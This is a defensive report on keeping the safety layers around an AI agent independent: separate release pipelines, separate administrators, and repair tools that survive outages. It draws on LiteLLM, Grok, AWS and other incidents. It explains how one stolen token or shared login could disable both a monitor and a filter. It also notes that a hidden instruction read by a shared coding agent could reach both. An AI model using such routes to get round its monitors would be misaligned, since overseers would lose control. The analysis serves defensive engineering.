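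Some of the new protections worked at first. The intruder proposed a change to the release repository but couldn't get the required approvals, and then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Staff had relaxed that rule the same week to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because they wanted to publish more often. The intruder supplied both approvals with the engineers' stolen tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the device requirement anyway.

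On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the intruder had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later analysis shows that they weren't independent, since one token could override both the repository's restrictions and the release approval.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, and that no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach. Customers of LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected. Restricted access slowed part of LiteLLM's response. Staff had PyPI's copies frozen about 100 minutes after publication, but removing the Docker images took almost an hour longer because they had to wake the few people with access.

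### What a separate pipeline consists of

Suppose the invented retailer now sets up its second pipeline, for the action monitor, the audit log and the shut-off. Five parts have to be separate:

- The source repository needs its own rules about who may change and approve code, and the agent's developers must not be able to alter those rules.
- The build machines should handle nothing else, and a scanner on them should be able to read the code but not the release credentials.
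- The signing keys, which prove where a release came from, must be out of reach of the agent's pipeline.
- The release credentials should work only for the monitor and the log, and preferably expire within minutes.
- The rollout schedule should keep a shared component from changing in the agent and the monitor on the same day.

LiteLLM adopted much of this within one project. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *April Townhall Updates* that isolating the steps is meant to stop a single compromised step from inheriting broad access. But the steps still belonged to one GitHub organisation, whose owner could change the rules for all of them, much as a management account can for a company's cloud accounts. The retailer therefore needs a second organisation for its monitor's code, with an owner's login that is never used for daily work or given to an experimental tool. OpenAI's incident in the summer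 of 2026 also involved access to pipeline credentials.

A separate deployment pipeline would not have protected a second safety layer on the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, because the layer would have stopped when Windows did. Layers that must survive a faulty kernel update need to run on separate machines, preferably ones that don't receive the same update at the same time.

### Staged release, build records and independent rebuilding

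In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a few machines, waits, and continues only if they still work. The wait must be long enough for a fault to appear, and someone must be able to stop the rollout. CrowdStrike's fault would have been easy to catch this way because each computer crashed soon after receiving the file. If the first group had been 1,000 machines, the outage would have been limited to about that many.

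Malicious code that steals passwords while everything else works normally is harder to notice. Waiting a day before installing any new version can still help users, because outsiders may discover the problem first, as they did within hours for all the malicious LiteLLM versions. Waiting would not have helped with Trivy's moved tags, since to the customer those weren't new versions. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so most organisations need a faster route for them, with fewer checks.

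In a signed build record, the builder states which machines built a program and from which source code. The user's system can refuse any program whose record is missing or doesn't match the system's rules. This check would have exposed the LiteLLM packages of March, which no official pipeline had built. It would not have stopped CrowdStrike's update, because the file came from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the company protects these files from tampering, but nobody had tampered with this one.

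In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious version after the intruder had redirected the release process to take code from a different repository. A signature proves only that the holder of the key approved something. A build record could have revealed the change if it listed that repository and if users' systems checked that the code came from the right one. A record that named only the release repository would have looked normal. In November, LiteLLM switched to signing without a stored key, which makes a signing key harder to steal but can't stop a pipeline from signing whatever its controllers tell it to build.

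In independent rebuilding, someone outside the original pipeline builds the program from the reviewed source code on other machines and compares the result with the published version. An intruder then has to compromise both builders or get malicious code past the review. An exact comparison requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file, and making a large program reproducible can take a lot of work. Python packages allow simpler comparisons because they largely consist of readable source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source and found that all matched. The same check on each new release would have flagged the malicious ones.

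The table's answers are inferences from the published accounts, and they assume that somebody had the measure in place and acted on it.

| Measure | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Trivy, March 2026 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes, the first machines would have crashed | With a day's wait, for the new version but not the moved tags | Yes, with a day's wait | Yes, with a day's wait |
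| Signed build record | No, the file was genuine | Doubtful, since Trivy's own automation released the new version | Yes, no official pipeline had built the packages | Only if it named the true source of the code |
| Independent rebuild | No, the result would have had the same fault | Yes for the new version, if built from reviewed code | Yes | Yes, if built from reviewed code |

A simpler check was available for Trivy's moved tags. GitHub had signed the original code changes, but the intruders' replacements were unsigned. A pipeline that required a signature, or the exact fingerprint of the code, would have blocked the replacements.

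### The argument for one common platform

A second pipeline needs its own machines, keys and rules, maintained with the same care as the first. Google's security engineers argue in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that the safety of software depends mostly on the environment in which people write, build and release it. They say that asking every team to follow long lists of precautions doesn't work, because even experts make mistakes when they have to be careful thousands of times. They recommend building the precautions into a common platform, so that the unsafe choice is difficult or impossible.

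Their best evidence comes from cross-site scripting, a common website flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Ten years earlier, each large Google web application had tens of these flaws a year. After Google built protection into its shared tools, the number fell to the low single digits a year across all the applications that use them. A small team maintains the tools for many thousands of developers. Few companies would have the resources to repeat that work in a second pipeline.

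Google applies the same approach to releases. A program typically needs a signed record that a trusted system built it from a repository where a second person reviews every change before it can run in a sensitive role. People normally can't change live systems directly and must use either automation that checks the request or an emergency route that records what they do. According to the article, defects in the platform's key components remain a risk, but these components rarely change and experts can examine them thoroughly.

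Google is also an unusually favourable example, and it is describing its own work. The article's definition of a hazard covers accidental flaws but excludes attacks on developers through malicious code in their tools, so we can learn little from its figures about an attack like the one on Trivy. The rule requiring two people still helps against an intruder, but in October one intruder acted as two LiteLLM engineers.

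CrowdStrike's outage supports part of Google's argument. A good platform provides protections such as an automatic check that two lists have the same length, and CrowdStrike responded by improving its existing pipeline. A second pipeline with the same definitions file would have passed the same bad pattern. But the validator was a key component of the kind that experts are supposed to have examined thoroughly, and the error it missed reached millions of machines because no later step checked the update differently or slowed its release.

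Whether two weaker pipelines are safer than one well-guarded pipeline depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of taking over a single well-guarded pipeline that serves both the retailer's agent and its monitor. If the agent and monitor instead have separate, weaker pipelines, each with an independent 1 in 100 chance of takeover, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the single-pipeline risk. But the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 100, or about twenty times the single-pipeline risk.

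Losing both the agent and the monitor matters most here, because the monitor is there to catch what goes wrong with the agent. The common platform is better for a system that holds customers' data, where any successful intrusion may be a disaster. The advantage of two pipelines also disappears if they share an owner's login that an intruder can steal 1 time in 1,000. Intruders then compromise both about 11 times in 10,000, slightly more often than with the single platform, and the retailer has also paid for the second pipeline.

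A common platform is therefore the better choice for preventing well-understood mistakes, especially in organisations with few security specialists. Separation is worthwhile for the few layers that must keep working when the platform is faulty or an intruder controls it. The retailer can partly combine the two by using the same build software and templates for both pipelines but running them in separate organisations with different owners and credentials. It can also update those shared tools for the monitor a week later than for the agent, except for urgent repairs. A mistake in the templates would still reach both pipelines eventually, but the retailer would have a week to notice it in the agent's pipeline first.

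## Separate administrators: Grok, GitLab and Google

In LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October 2026, one owner's token could override both the repository's rules and the release approvals. Many safety layers have someone with that much power over them. In 2025 the AI company xAI admitted that one employee had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. Google and the software company GitLab have published designs meant to prevent any one person from making such changes alone.

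### The changes to Grok's instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation with its chatbot. It works as a safety layer when the instructions cover what the model should refuse or how it should treat disputed claims. It is also unusually easy to alter, since a one-line edit changes the chatbot's behaviour for every user at once.

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see the prompt because xAI, which Musk founded, deliberately left it open to inspection. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company removed the line once users pointed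 it out. According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, so xAI seems to have had a review step.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this went on for several hours. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), the fixes came the same day, and xAI's explanation came nearly two days after the change.

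VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces that explanation. xAI wrote that the change had "circumvented" its prompt review process but didn't say how. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing prompts without review, and have a team on duty around the clock to handle bad answers that automated systems miss. Newsday attributes the change to one employee, though xAI didn't specify in its statement how many people took part. Grok's posts about a "rogue employee" aren't evidence either way, because a chatbot has no information about who edited its instructions.

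After the February change, Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because the prompts were open and users had caught the problem. Users did provide a check that no xAI administrator could switch off, but they could react only after the public had received the altered answers, and only if the prompt they saw was the one in use.

That condition failed in July, when an update to other code fed outdated instructions into Grok, which then posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours, less than two months after xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring. The software developer Simon Willison found that the lines xAI later blamed had never appeared among the prompts it published. Staff copied those prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested updating the public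 copy automatically with each release. As far as xAI has disclosed, this change was an ordinary software update, unlike the earlier ones. Reviewing the prompt file would not have been enough, because people who released other code could also change Grok's instructions.

### GitLab's second identity for administrators

GitLab, which makes software for storing and releasing code, publishes much of its staff handbook. Employees who need lasting administrator powers get a second, "black" account alongside their ordinary "purple" one.

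GitLab's *Okta Admin Onboarding* describes how to set up an administrator account. After the required approvals, one of two named employees creates the account in Okta, the company's identity provider, and adds it to the groups that have administrator powers. The new administrator sets a 64-character password, registers a physical security key and creates a separate browser profile. They also open a second account with the password manager 1Password, and may keep its master password only in their memory and on paper in a safe place. Finally, they change the Okta password again and save it only in the new vault, so a thief who opens their ordinary vault won't find it. GitLab estimates that this takes 15 to 30 minutes for the employee who creates the account and 30 to 45 minutes for the new administrator, not counting the approvals.

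GitLab's *Identity Architecture Boundaries* describes further protections around these accounts, including a private network connection, read-only access by default, and a second person's approval before anyone temporarily takes on a more powerful role. The outermost protections are Jamf, which manages settings and software on staff laptops, and SentinelOne, which monitors the laptops for signs of intrusion.

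Both identities are on the same laptop, however, and so depend on the same Jamf and SentinelOne systems. Whoever controls Jamf can install a program on the laptop that could take over the administrator's open session. A security key stops an intruder who has only the password, but not a program like this. A faulty SentinelOne update like CrowdStrike's could also lock the administrator out of both identities at once.

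The two identities also share GitLab's Okta system, so an Okta administrator with enough permissions could take over either. GitLab has partly addressed this by having new administrators register their security key directly with Google as well as with Okta, and the design includes a similar check at AWS. An intruder who controlled Okta would still have to get past those checks. GitLab's *Identity and Access Management (IAM) v3* says the aim is to ensure that "no single vendor breach" can compromise the boundaries, but GitLab hasn't published enough detail to show whether it has achieved this for Okta.

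GitLab's *Identity Kingdoms and Tech Stack* divides the company's systems into "kingdoms" for business, cloud and product, which different teams manage. But according to GitLab's *Identity Infrastructure Management*, one team manages the top level of the company's AWS and Google Cloud organisations, as well as the administrator accounts and many of the group memberships. GitLab also lists Teleport, the tool it names for two-person approval, as a future addition there, so that approval may not have covered every system when GitLab described it.

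### Google's limits on acting alone

Google instead tries to remove "unilateral" access to production, the systems that serve its customers. In a description of its internal controls last updated in June 2024, Google defines access as unilateral if no other authorised person has to approve it. It is strictest about what it calls foundational services. These include the systems that manage identities and permissions, because a failure there could affect every Google product.

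Most employees can't log in to a production machine directly. They send commands through a "safe proxy", a program that accepts only certain commands and records each one. Those who need broader powers can ask for temporary membership of a production role, usually for less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must refer to an ongoing emergency.

Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's machines, enforces the company's rule that a second person must review new software. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that the rule covers configuration as well as code, and that by default Borg applies it even to employees who are otherwise allowed to release software.

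| Kind of access | Normal rule | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless command through a proxy, such as listing resource use | One person may run it | Same |
| Risky command, such as deleting data or turning down a service | A second person must approve | A second person must still approve |
| New code or configuration | A second engineer must review it | A developer can override the check by giving a reason, which alerts the security team and the service's owners |
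| Foundational services | Nobody may act alone | A second person must still approve |
| A lockout, when Google's own controls keep its staff out | Not applicable | One person may log in alone with special keys that Google stores offline |

A similar check at xAI would probably have blocked the February and May edits, because a prompt is configuration and Borg checks configuration when a program starts. An employee could still have used the emergency override, but two teams would have received an alert immediately instead of learning about the change from users. Google exempts some frequently revised machine-learning code from prior review and relies on other controls that it doesn't describe. The Grok changes are a good reason not to extend that exemption to prompts that serve the public, even though engineers revise prompts often too.

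Google acknowledges in its book on building secure systems that a safe proxy is a central machine an attacker could take over, and that staff may resist using it. To limit the damage from a takeover, Google has the proxy act with each caller's permissions and gives it no special powers. Google describes its longer-term goal as letting people change production only through automation, which requires a lot of new tools and approval systems that keep working when something else has failed.

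The second person also has to understand what they are approving. Bowman, Gesher and colleagues (2016) warn in *Security architecture* that reviewers need an administrator's knowledge to understand another administrator's commands, and that a malicious administrator can easily disguise what a command does. They recommend writing routine changes as scripts that another administrator reviews before an automated system runs them.

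### A test for overlapping administrators

Approval by a second person doesn't by itself separate two layers. If the same five engineers approve each other's changes to both the filter and the monitor, any two of them can disable both.

Two layers have non-overlapping administrators if nobody, and no program, can disable both. Disabling includes leaving a layer running but useless, for instance by raising the monitor's alarm threshold. If D(A) is the set of people and programs able to disable layer A, and D(B) is the same set for layer B, the condition is

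D(A) ∩ D(B) = ∅,

which means that no name appears on both lists. The difficulty is in making the lists complete:

1. List everyone, and every program, with direct power to stop or change layer A.
2. Add anyone who can obtain that power. This includes people who can reset an administrator's password, change the membership of an administrator group, approve releases to the layer or manage the identity provider.
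3. Repeat the second step for each name just added, until the list stops growing.
4. Do the same for layer B, and look for names on both lists.

At GitLab, an account becomes an administrator account when it is added to the right Okta group, so anyone who can edit that group belongs on the list. Programs can change groups too. Google's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* warn that when a company's identity provider copies its groups to Google Cloud, it does so with administrator privileges and is exempt from Google's group-sharing restrictions. Someone who manages the provider might therefore be able to add an outsider to a group even if Google's settings would normally prevent it.

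Suppose the invented retailer has given its monitor a separate account and pipeline. Ana and Ben run the output filter, and Chloe and Dev run the action monitor. Chloe and Dev log in with security keys registered directly with the monitor's account, so the company's identity provider does not control their logins. Gita, an engineer on the warehouse team, releases new versions of the monitor when Dev is on holiday. Erik manages the identity provider.

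| Kind of power | Output filter | Action monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Can change or stop it directly | Ana, Ben | Chloe, Dev |
| Can release a new version | Ana, Ben, the agent's pipeline | Chloe, Dev, Gita, the monitor's pipeline |
| Can take over one of those people's logins | Erik | Erik, through Gita |

The first two rows have no name in common. But Gita has no special login for a job she does two weeks a year, so she uses her ordinary one. Erik can reset her password, register a new security key in her name and then release a version of the monitor that never raises an alarm. He can take over Ana's login in the same way and switch off the filter. Even if Erik is trustworthy, an intruder who steals his login has the same powers.

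The retailer can fix this by giving Gita a second login with its own key, registered directly with the monitor's release system. Going by GitLab's estimates, that would probably take about an hour of staff time. A rule against releasing your own changes would also help, but an intruder with Erik's powers could get around it if the second approver had an ordinary login too.

### How much a second approver adds

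A rough calculation can compare the two measures. Suppose the filter and the monitor have four administrators between them, and an intruder has a 1 in 100 chance each year of stealing any one administrator's login, independently of the others. The table shows how often, per 10,000 years, the intruder would have enough logins to disable both layers. In the last column, all four administrators also log in through one identity provider, which the intruder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over each year.

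| Arrangement | Separate logins | Shared identity provider |
|---|---|---|
| All four manage both layers, and each can act alone | 394 | 404 |
| All four manage both layers, and any two must agree | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Two people manage each layer, and each can act alone | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Two people manage each layer, and both must agree | 0.0001 | 10.0 |

When logins are separate, requiring a second approver reduces the risk about as much as dividing the administrators does, and doing both nearly eliminates it. When logins share an identity provider, the figure stays at 10 or above in every arrangement, because an intruder who controls the provider can log in as all four people and supply every approval. The figures for separate logins are optimistic, since a convincing fake login page that fools one administrator may fool the others.

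The last arrangement has an obvious practical problem. If either of a layer's two administrators is ill, nobody can change that layer.

### Who controls the logs

A log of what administrators do is much less useful if those administrators can edit it. Bowman and colleagues describe how someone who runs an application and also has access to its audit data could turn off logging, sign in as an ordinary user and copy data out. They recommend that nobody should control the systems that hold records of their own actions. They also object to the common arrangement in which each level of administrator has all the powers of the level below plus more, and propose giving each role powers that no other role has.

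The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers separation of duties and protection of audit records in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Control AC-5 requires organisations to identify which duties need separating and to set people's permissions accordingly. NIST explains that this includes ensuring that staff who administer access do not also administer audit functions. Control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Its optional additions include storing the records on a physically different system, letting only some privileged users manage the logging, and requiring two people to agree before anyone deletes records.

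AC-5 leaves it to each organisation to decide which duties need separating, so a company could formally comply and still have someone like Erik. At GitLab, the team that manages administrator accounts and group memberships is also responsible for "audit-related service accounts", the logins that auditing programs use. That doesn't mean the team can alter the logs, and GitLab says staff from several teams monitor sensitive areas through controls it keeps hidden. But someone applying the overlap test would need to check whether control over those logins would let the team stop auditors from seeing activity.

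### Why few organisations manage it

Giving each safety layer its own administrators takes more people than many companies have. If each engineer is on call one week in three, keeping one person available at all hours takes three engineers. Two layers that each need two people available at any hour to approve a change therefore take 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 engineers. A start-up with six engineers can't staff this, and even a large company may not want to wake two people for every fault.

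The retailer can reduce the number by treating safe and dangerous changes differently. Any engineer on call could stop the refund agent without a second person's approval, because a mistake would only delay some refunds. Restarting the agent, loosening a rule or switching off the monitor would need that approval, and those changes can usually wait until morning. This works less well for a system that people depend on at night, because stopping it is also dangerous. NIST cautions organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when public safety depends on an immediate response.

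GitLab describes its existing processes for checking permissions as mostly manual and time-consuming. Managers often approve requests by ticking a box that anyone can tick, so someone has to verify afterwards who ticked it. GitLab planned to replace much of this in 2024 with a program that reads written policies and adjusts group memberships to match. That should leave fewer forgotten permissions, but such a program can change many administrator groups at once. The program and anyone who can approve changes to its policies therefore belong on the list for every layer those groups control.

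Emergency access, almost by design, lets the same person reach more than one layer. Google's lockout keys let one person log in alone, and Google relies on offline storage and complete session transcripts to discourage misuse. A smaller organisation could keep a separate emergency key for each layer, each in its own safe, and make sure that nobody can open more than one. It also has to test in advance that the keys work while the ordinary login system is down.

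Central login makes it easier to cut off departing employees than separate logins do. When an employee leaves GitLab, its personnel system notifies Okta within about an hour, and the person loses access to everything that relies on Okta. Chloe and Dev's directly registered keys would keep working until someone remembered to remove them. A former administrator with a working key may well be a greater risk than an intruder in the identity provider, so the retailer should use separate logins only for the layers that need them and check those logins whenever someone leaves or changes jobs.

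AI agents also belong on the lists, though they are easy to overlook. An agent that works on an employee's computer often acts with that employee's login, so it can do whatever the employee can. If Ana and Chloe both use the same coding agent, the agent can reach both the filter and the monitor, even though no person can. If they both ask it to read a document that contains a hidden malicious instruction, that instruction could affect both layers. Similarly, if two reviewers let copies of one model read and approve changes for them, a change that misleads the model may get both approvals.

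The usual remedy is to give the agent its own login with fewer permissions than the employee's. Chloe's agent could then propose changes to the monitor but not approve or release them. The release system could also require someone to touch a physical security key to approve each change, which a program can't do. This protects the monitor only if that person reads the change first.

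## Monitoring and repair tools that fail with the system: OpenAI in 2024 and AWS in 2025

Giving a safety layer its own administrators helps only if they can reach it when something goes wrong. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of an outage within minutes but took hours to fix it, because the outage had locked them out of the system they needed to repair. In October 2025, a fault in one AWS region stopped customers, including some whose programs ran in other regions, from logging in or contacting support.

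### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of computers that Kubernetes software manages together. Each cluster has its own control plane and a data plane, where programs run. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the company released a new monitoring service to collect detailed measurements from its control planes.

The service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send the control plane requests that needed heavy processing, and the processing per request grew with the size of the cluster. If it grows in proportion to size, the control plane of a cluster ten times as large has a hundred times the work, because ten times as many machines send requests that each need ten times the processing. The control plane stopped working in most of the large clusters.

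Engineers had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. They had checked how much processor time and memory the service would use in every cluster, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

Delayed symptoms then hid the problem during the release. Programs in a cluster find each other through DNS, which translates names into machines' numeric addresses. In OpenAI's clusters, DNS depended on the control plane, but each machine kept a copy of recent addresses, so programs kept working until those copies expired over the next 20 minutes. The release continued because its checks focused on the health of the programs and too little on the health of the clusters. When the copies expired, the machines all needed fresh addresses, which put even more load on the control planes.

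Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. By 3:16, when customers were only beginning to notice, the engineers knew the cause. Normally they would have removed the new service straight away, but that required a command to the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept it. They tried three things at once:

- they shrank the clusters, so that fewer machines sent requests;
- they blocked network access to the control planes' administrative interface, to keep new requests out;
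- they gave the control planes more computing power.

Together, these measures restored enough control to remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38, nearly four and a half hours after customers first noticed problems. Some clusters took longer because many of their programs tried to download what they needed at the same time.

OpenAI's alarms worked, but the engineers couldn't act on them. A shut-off that stops an AI agent through the control plane would have the same problem when the control plane is overloaded. In this outage the products soon stopped, so the main harm was downtime. But for up to 20 minutes, programs kept running while engineers had little control over them. That would be more dangerous if one of those programs were an agent issuing refunds.

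### How the AWS fault began

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) describes as AWS's most popular region (a group of data centres). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a plan of which machines should answer requests to DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, each in a different zone of the region, write the plans into DNS. The fault needed two Enactors to interact in an unlikely way:

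1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

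The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to correct them by hand. AWS had placed the three Enactors in separate zones so that losing one zone wouldn't stop the updates. But all three wrote to the same records, and this fault couldn't have happened with only one Enactor.

### How it spread

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored them at 2:25 a.m. The consequences lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

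AWS rents out virtual computers that run on its physical servers. The system that manages those servers needs DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. During the fault, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and all the leases were renewed by 5:28 a.m. By then, another system had a backlog of network settings to send to new machines.

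Because of that backlog, AWS's health checks tested new machines before the network settings had arrived. When the checks failed, they took equipment out of service, even though much of it was working normally, then put it back when a later check succeeded. The changing results overloaded the checking system, which then removed even more capacity. Connection errors subsided only after engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

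Several of the functions that customers use to manage their systems failed too. All times are Pacific.

| Function | Who had trouble | When |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the web console | Ordinary AWS users, and companies whose AWS identity service was in Northern Virginia | 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. |
| Logging in to the console in other regions | Root users and some companies with outside identity providers | 11:51 p.m. to 1:25 a.m. |
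| Temporary credentials for programs and roles | Customers in Northern Virginia | Until 1:19 a.m., and again from 8:31 to 9:59 a.m. |
| Database queries in Redshift | Customers in every region who used AWS logins | 11:47 p.m. to 1:20 a.m. |
| Opening or reading support cases | Customers using the support website or its programming interface | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. |

Redshift, a database for analysing large amounts of data, failed in every region for customers whose logins were not stored in Redshift itself, because a defect made it look up users' groups in Northern Virginia. The support website moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information then returned invalid data. AWS had prepared for that system to stop responding but not for invalid data, so the website locked out legitimate customers.

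### Why separate accounts did not help

Separate accounts limit who can give commands, but they don't each get their own copy of DynamoDB or the login service. If the invented retailer had kept its agent and its monitor in separate accounts in Northern Virginia, both would have relied on the same missing addresses.

Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, so the retailer's agent could have kept issuing refunds as long as it didn't need a service that had failed. Meanwhile, the monitor's administrators might have been unable to log in for 94 minutes. If the monitor's machine had crashed in the night, they might have waited until morning for a replacement. Converge Digest's *DNS Failure Triggers Multi-Service AWS Disruption in US-EAST-1* (2025) lists CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, among the affected services. A second Converge Digest report adds CloudTrail, which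 records the commands people and programs give in an account.

A second region would have helped more than a second account. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though the copies were slightly out of date. But as the table shows, some logins in other regions also depended on Northern Virginia. Earlier outages had given warning of such failures. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a 2015 DynamoDB failure in the same part of the country that spread to other services, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a 2021 outage in Northern Virginia that also began with DNS errors.

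### Facebook in 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its repair tools, its network and quick access to its buildings in the same outage. Facebook (2021) explains that a command meant to measure spare capacity accidentally disconnected the network between its data centres. A bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet when they can't reach the data centres, so all of them withdrew, and many internal repair tools stopped working without DNS. Facebook's separate network for emergency access was also down. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even on site. An employee quoted in APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* couldn't reach even other companies' tools. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone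 Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

### A second way in

After its outage, OpenAI promised its engineers emergency access to the control planes "in any circumstances". Facebook's experience shows that this is hard even with a second network. An emergency route has to work without the main network, DNS, login system and password store. The people using it also need a way to talk to each other that doesn't run on the broken system.

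Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, found several such dependencies during two outages in late 2025. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare acknowledges that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Customers had trouble logging in because the login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, which was down. Customers who were already logged in, or whose programs had their own tokens, could still make changes.

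By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup login routes for 18 key services. Previously, only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it reached few tools. Giving more people access speeds up repairs but also gives an intruder more logins to steal. Facebook decided that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That tradeoff seems right for protecting customers' data, but less so for a control that can only stop an agent.

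Security keys registered directly with an account would not have guaranteed access during the AWS outage, because even root users had trouble logging in. The retailer therefore also needs a way to stop refunds without the AWS console. The payments system's short-lived pass would work, as long as the shut-off that renews it doesn't depend on the failed services.

### Working without the control plane

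OpenAI also decided to make its data plane less dependent on the control plane, so that programs can find each other while the control plane is down. Computers running on AWS already had much of this protection. It matters more for a monitor than for most programs, because if the monitor keeps running, engineers don't have to repair it during an outage.

The usual way to keep a system working when its control plane fails is to store a local copy of whatever the control plane supplies. A commenter under Schneier's *Facebook Is Down* (2021), who installs door-badge systems, wrote that the panels beside the doors are supposed to use rules stored in their own memory when the network fails. A safety layer can also store its list of permitted actions locally.

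But a copy gradually goes out of date. In July 2025, someone at Google disconnected a working network switch instead of the spare one beside it, which cut off part of the network's control plane. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* reproduces Google's explanation that the network kept working as designed until its layout changed, then started losing data because its stored map was wrong. Copies can also conceal a fault, as the stored addresses did at OpenAI, so engineers need an alarm that goes off when a copy stops updating.

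Any limit on how long a layer may trust its copy is a compromise. A six-hour limit would have outlasted both OpenAI's outage and the AWS login failure. But an administrator whose access is revoked while the layer is cut off could keep that access for up to six hours, and an intruder might deliberately cut the connection to exploit this delay.

Some control planes also depend on themselves to start. Meta (2026) describes such circular dependencies in the system that starts and places its programs. Its deployment pipelines test for them before each release, and a separate recovery kit can start the essential parts if the tests miss one. Meta also found that its shutdown signals could stop the services sending them before other programs had received the signal, so those programs kept running. It fixed this by letting the control plane ignore shutdown signals connected with power failures. The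 retailer should check whether its shut-off could turn itself off before it has cut off the agent.

### Drills

Facebook had practised taking whole regions offline, and this helped it restart everything in 2021 without overloading its power supply. But it had never practised losing the network between all its data centres.

Meta now cuts power to entire regions without preparing them first. It started with regions that were not yet in service and copies of live ones, moved on to its newest and smallest live regions, and then tried large ones. It decided in advance to accept brief errors and a limited number of failed server racks, but not lost data, permanent damage or lasting effects outside the region. So far these drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta plans to extend them to regions serving live users.

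Few companies can afford this, but a drill can be much smaller. Cloudflare started with small teams, then had more than 200 people practise using its emergency routes on 7 April 2026. The retailer could block its normal login system for an hour and ask Chloe to stop the agent, then block something else in the next drill.

### When a layer loses contact

A safety layer that can't reach something it needs has to either block everything (failing closed) or let everything through (failing open).

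Google had to reconsider this choice after its outage of 12 June 2025. A policy with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and crashed Service Control, the program that checks requests to Google Cloud. Requests failed because nothing could check them. ThousandEyes (2025) measured an outage of more than two and a half hours. Google plans to make the program fail open, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. Failing open makes sense for checks on how much a customer may use. But Service Control also helps check whether a request is authorised, and letting unauthorised requests through could expose customers' data. Google doesn't specify in its incident report which checks will fail open.

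Some AI safety layers also fail open. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* told Azure OpenAI customers that if the filter was down or too slow, the model's answer would arrive unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. An application could check for this message and withhold the answer, but a developer who didn't know about it would have seen no sign when the filter occasionally stopped working.

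Cloudflare now first tries a third option, which it calls "fail stale": using the last configuration that worked. If there isn't one, it decides case by case. Its bot detector fails open, because Cloudflare would rather let some bots through than take its customers' websites offline.

Whether a layer fails open or closed affects how dangerous a shared dependency is. If the retailer's filter and monitor both fail open, losing the model they share removes both protections while the agent keeps working. If both fail closed, the same fault stops refunds, but nobody loses money to fraud. Failing closed can make up for some missing independence, but only if the layer detects that it has lost contact with the dependency. It doesn't help when a dependency returns wrong answers, as happened to AWS's support website.

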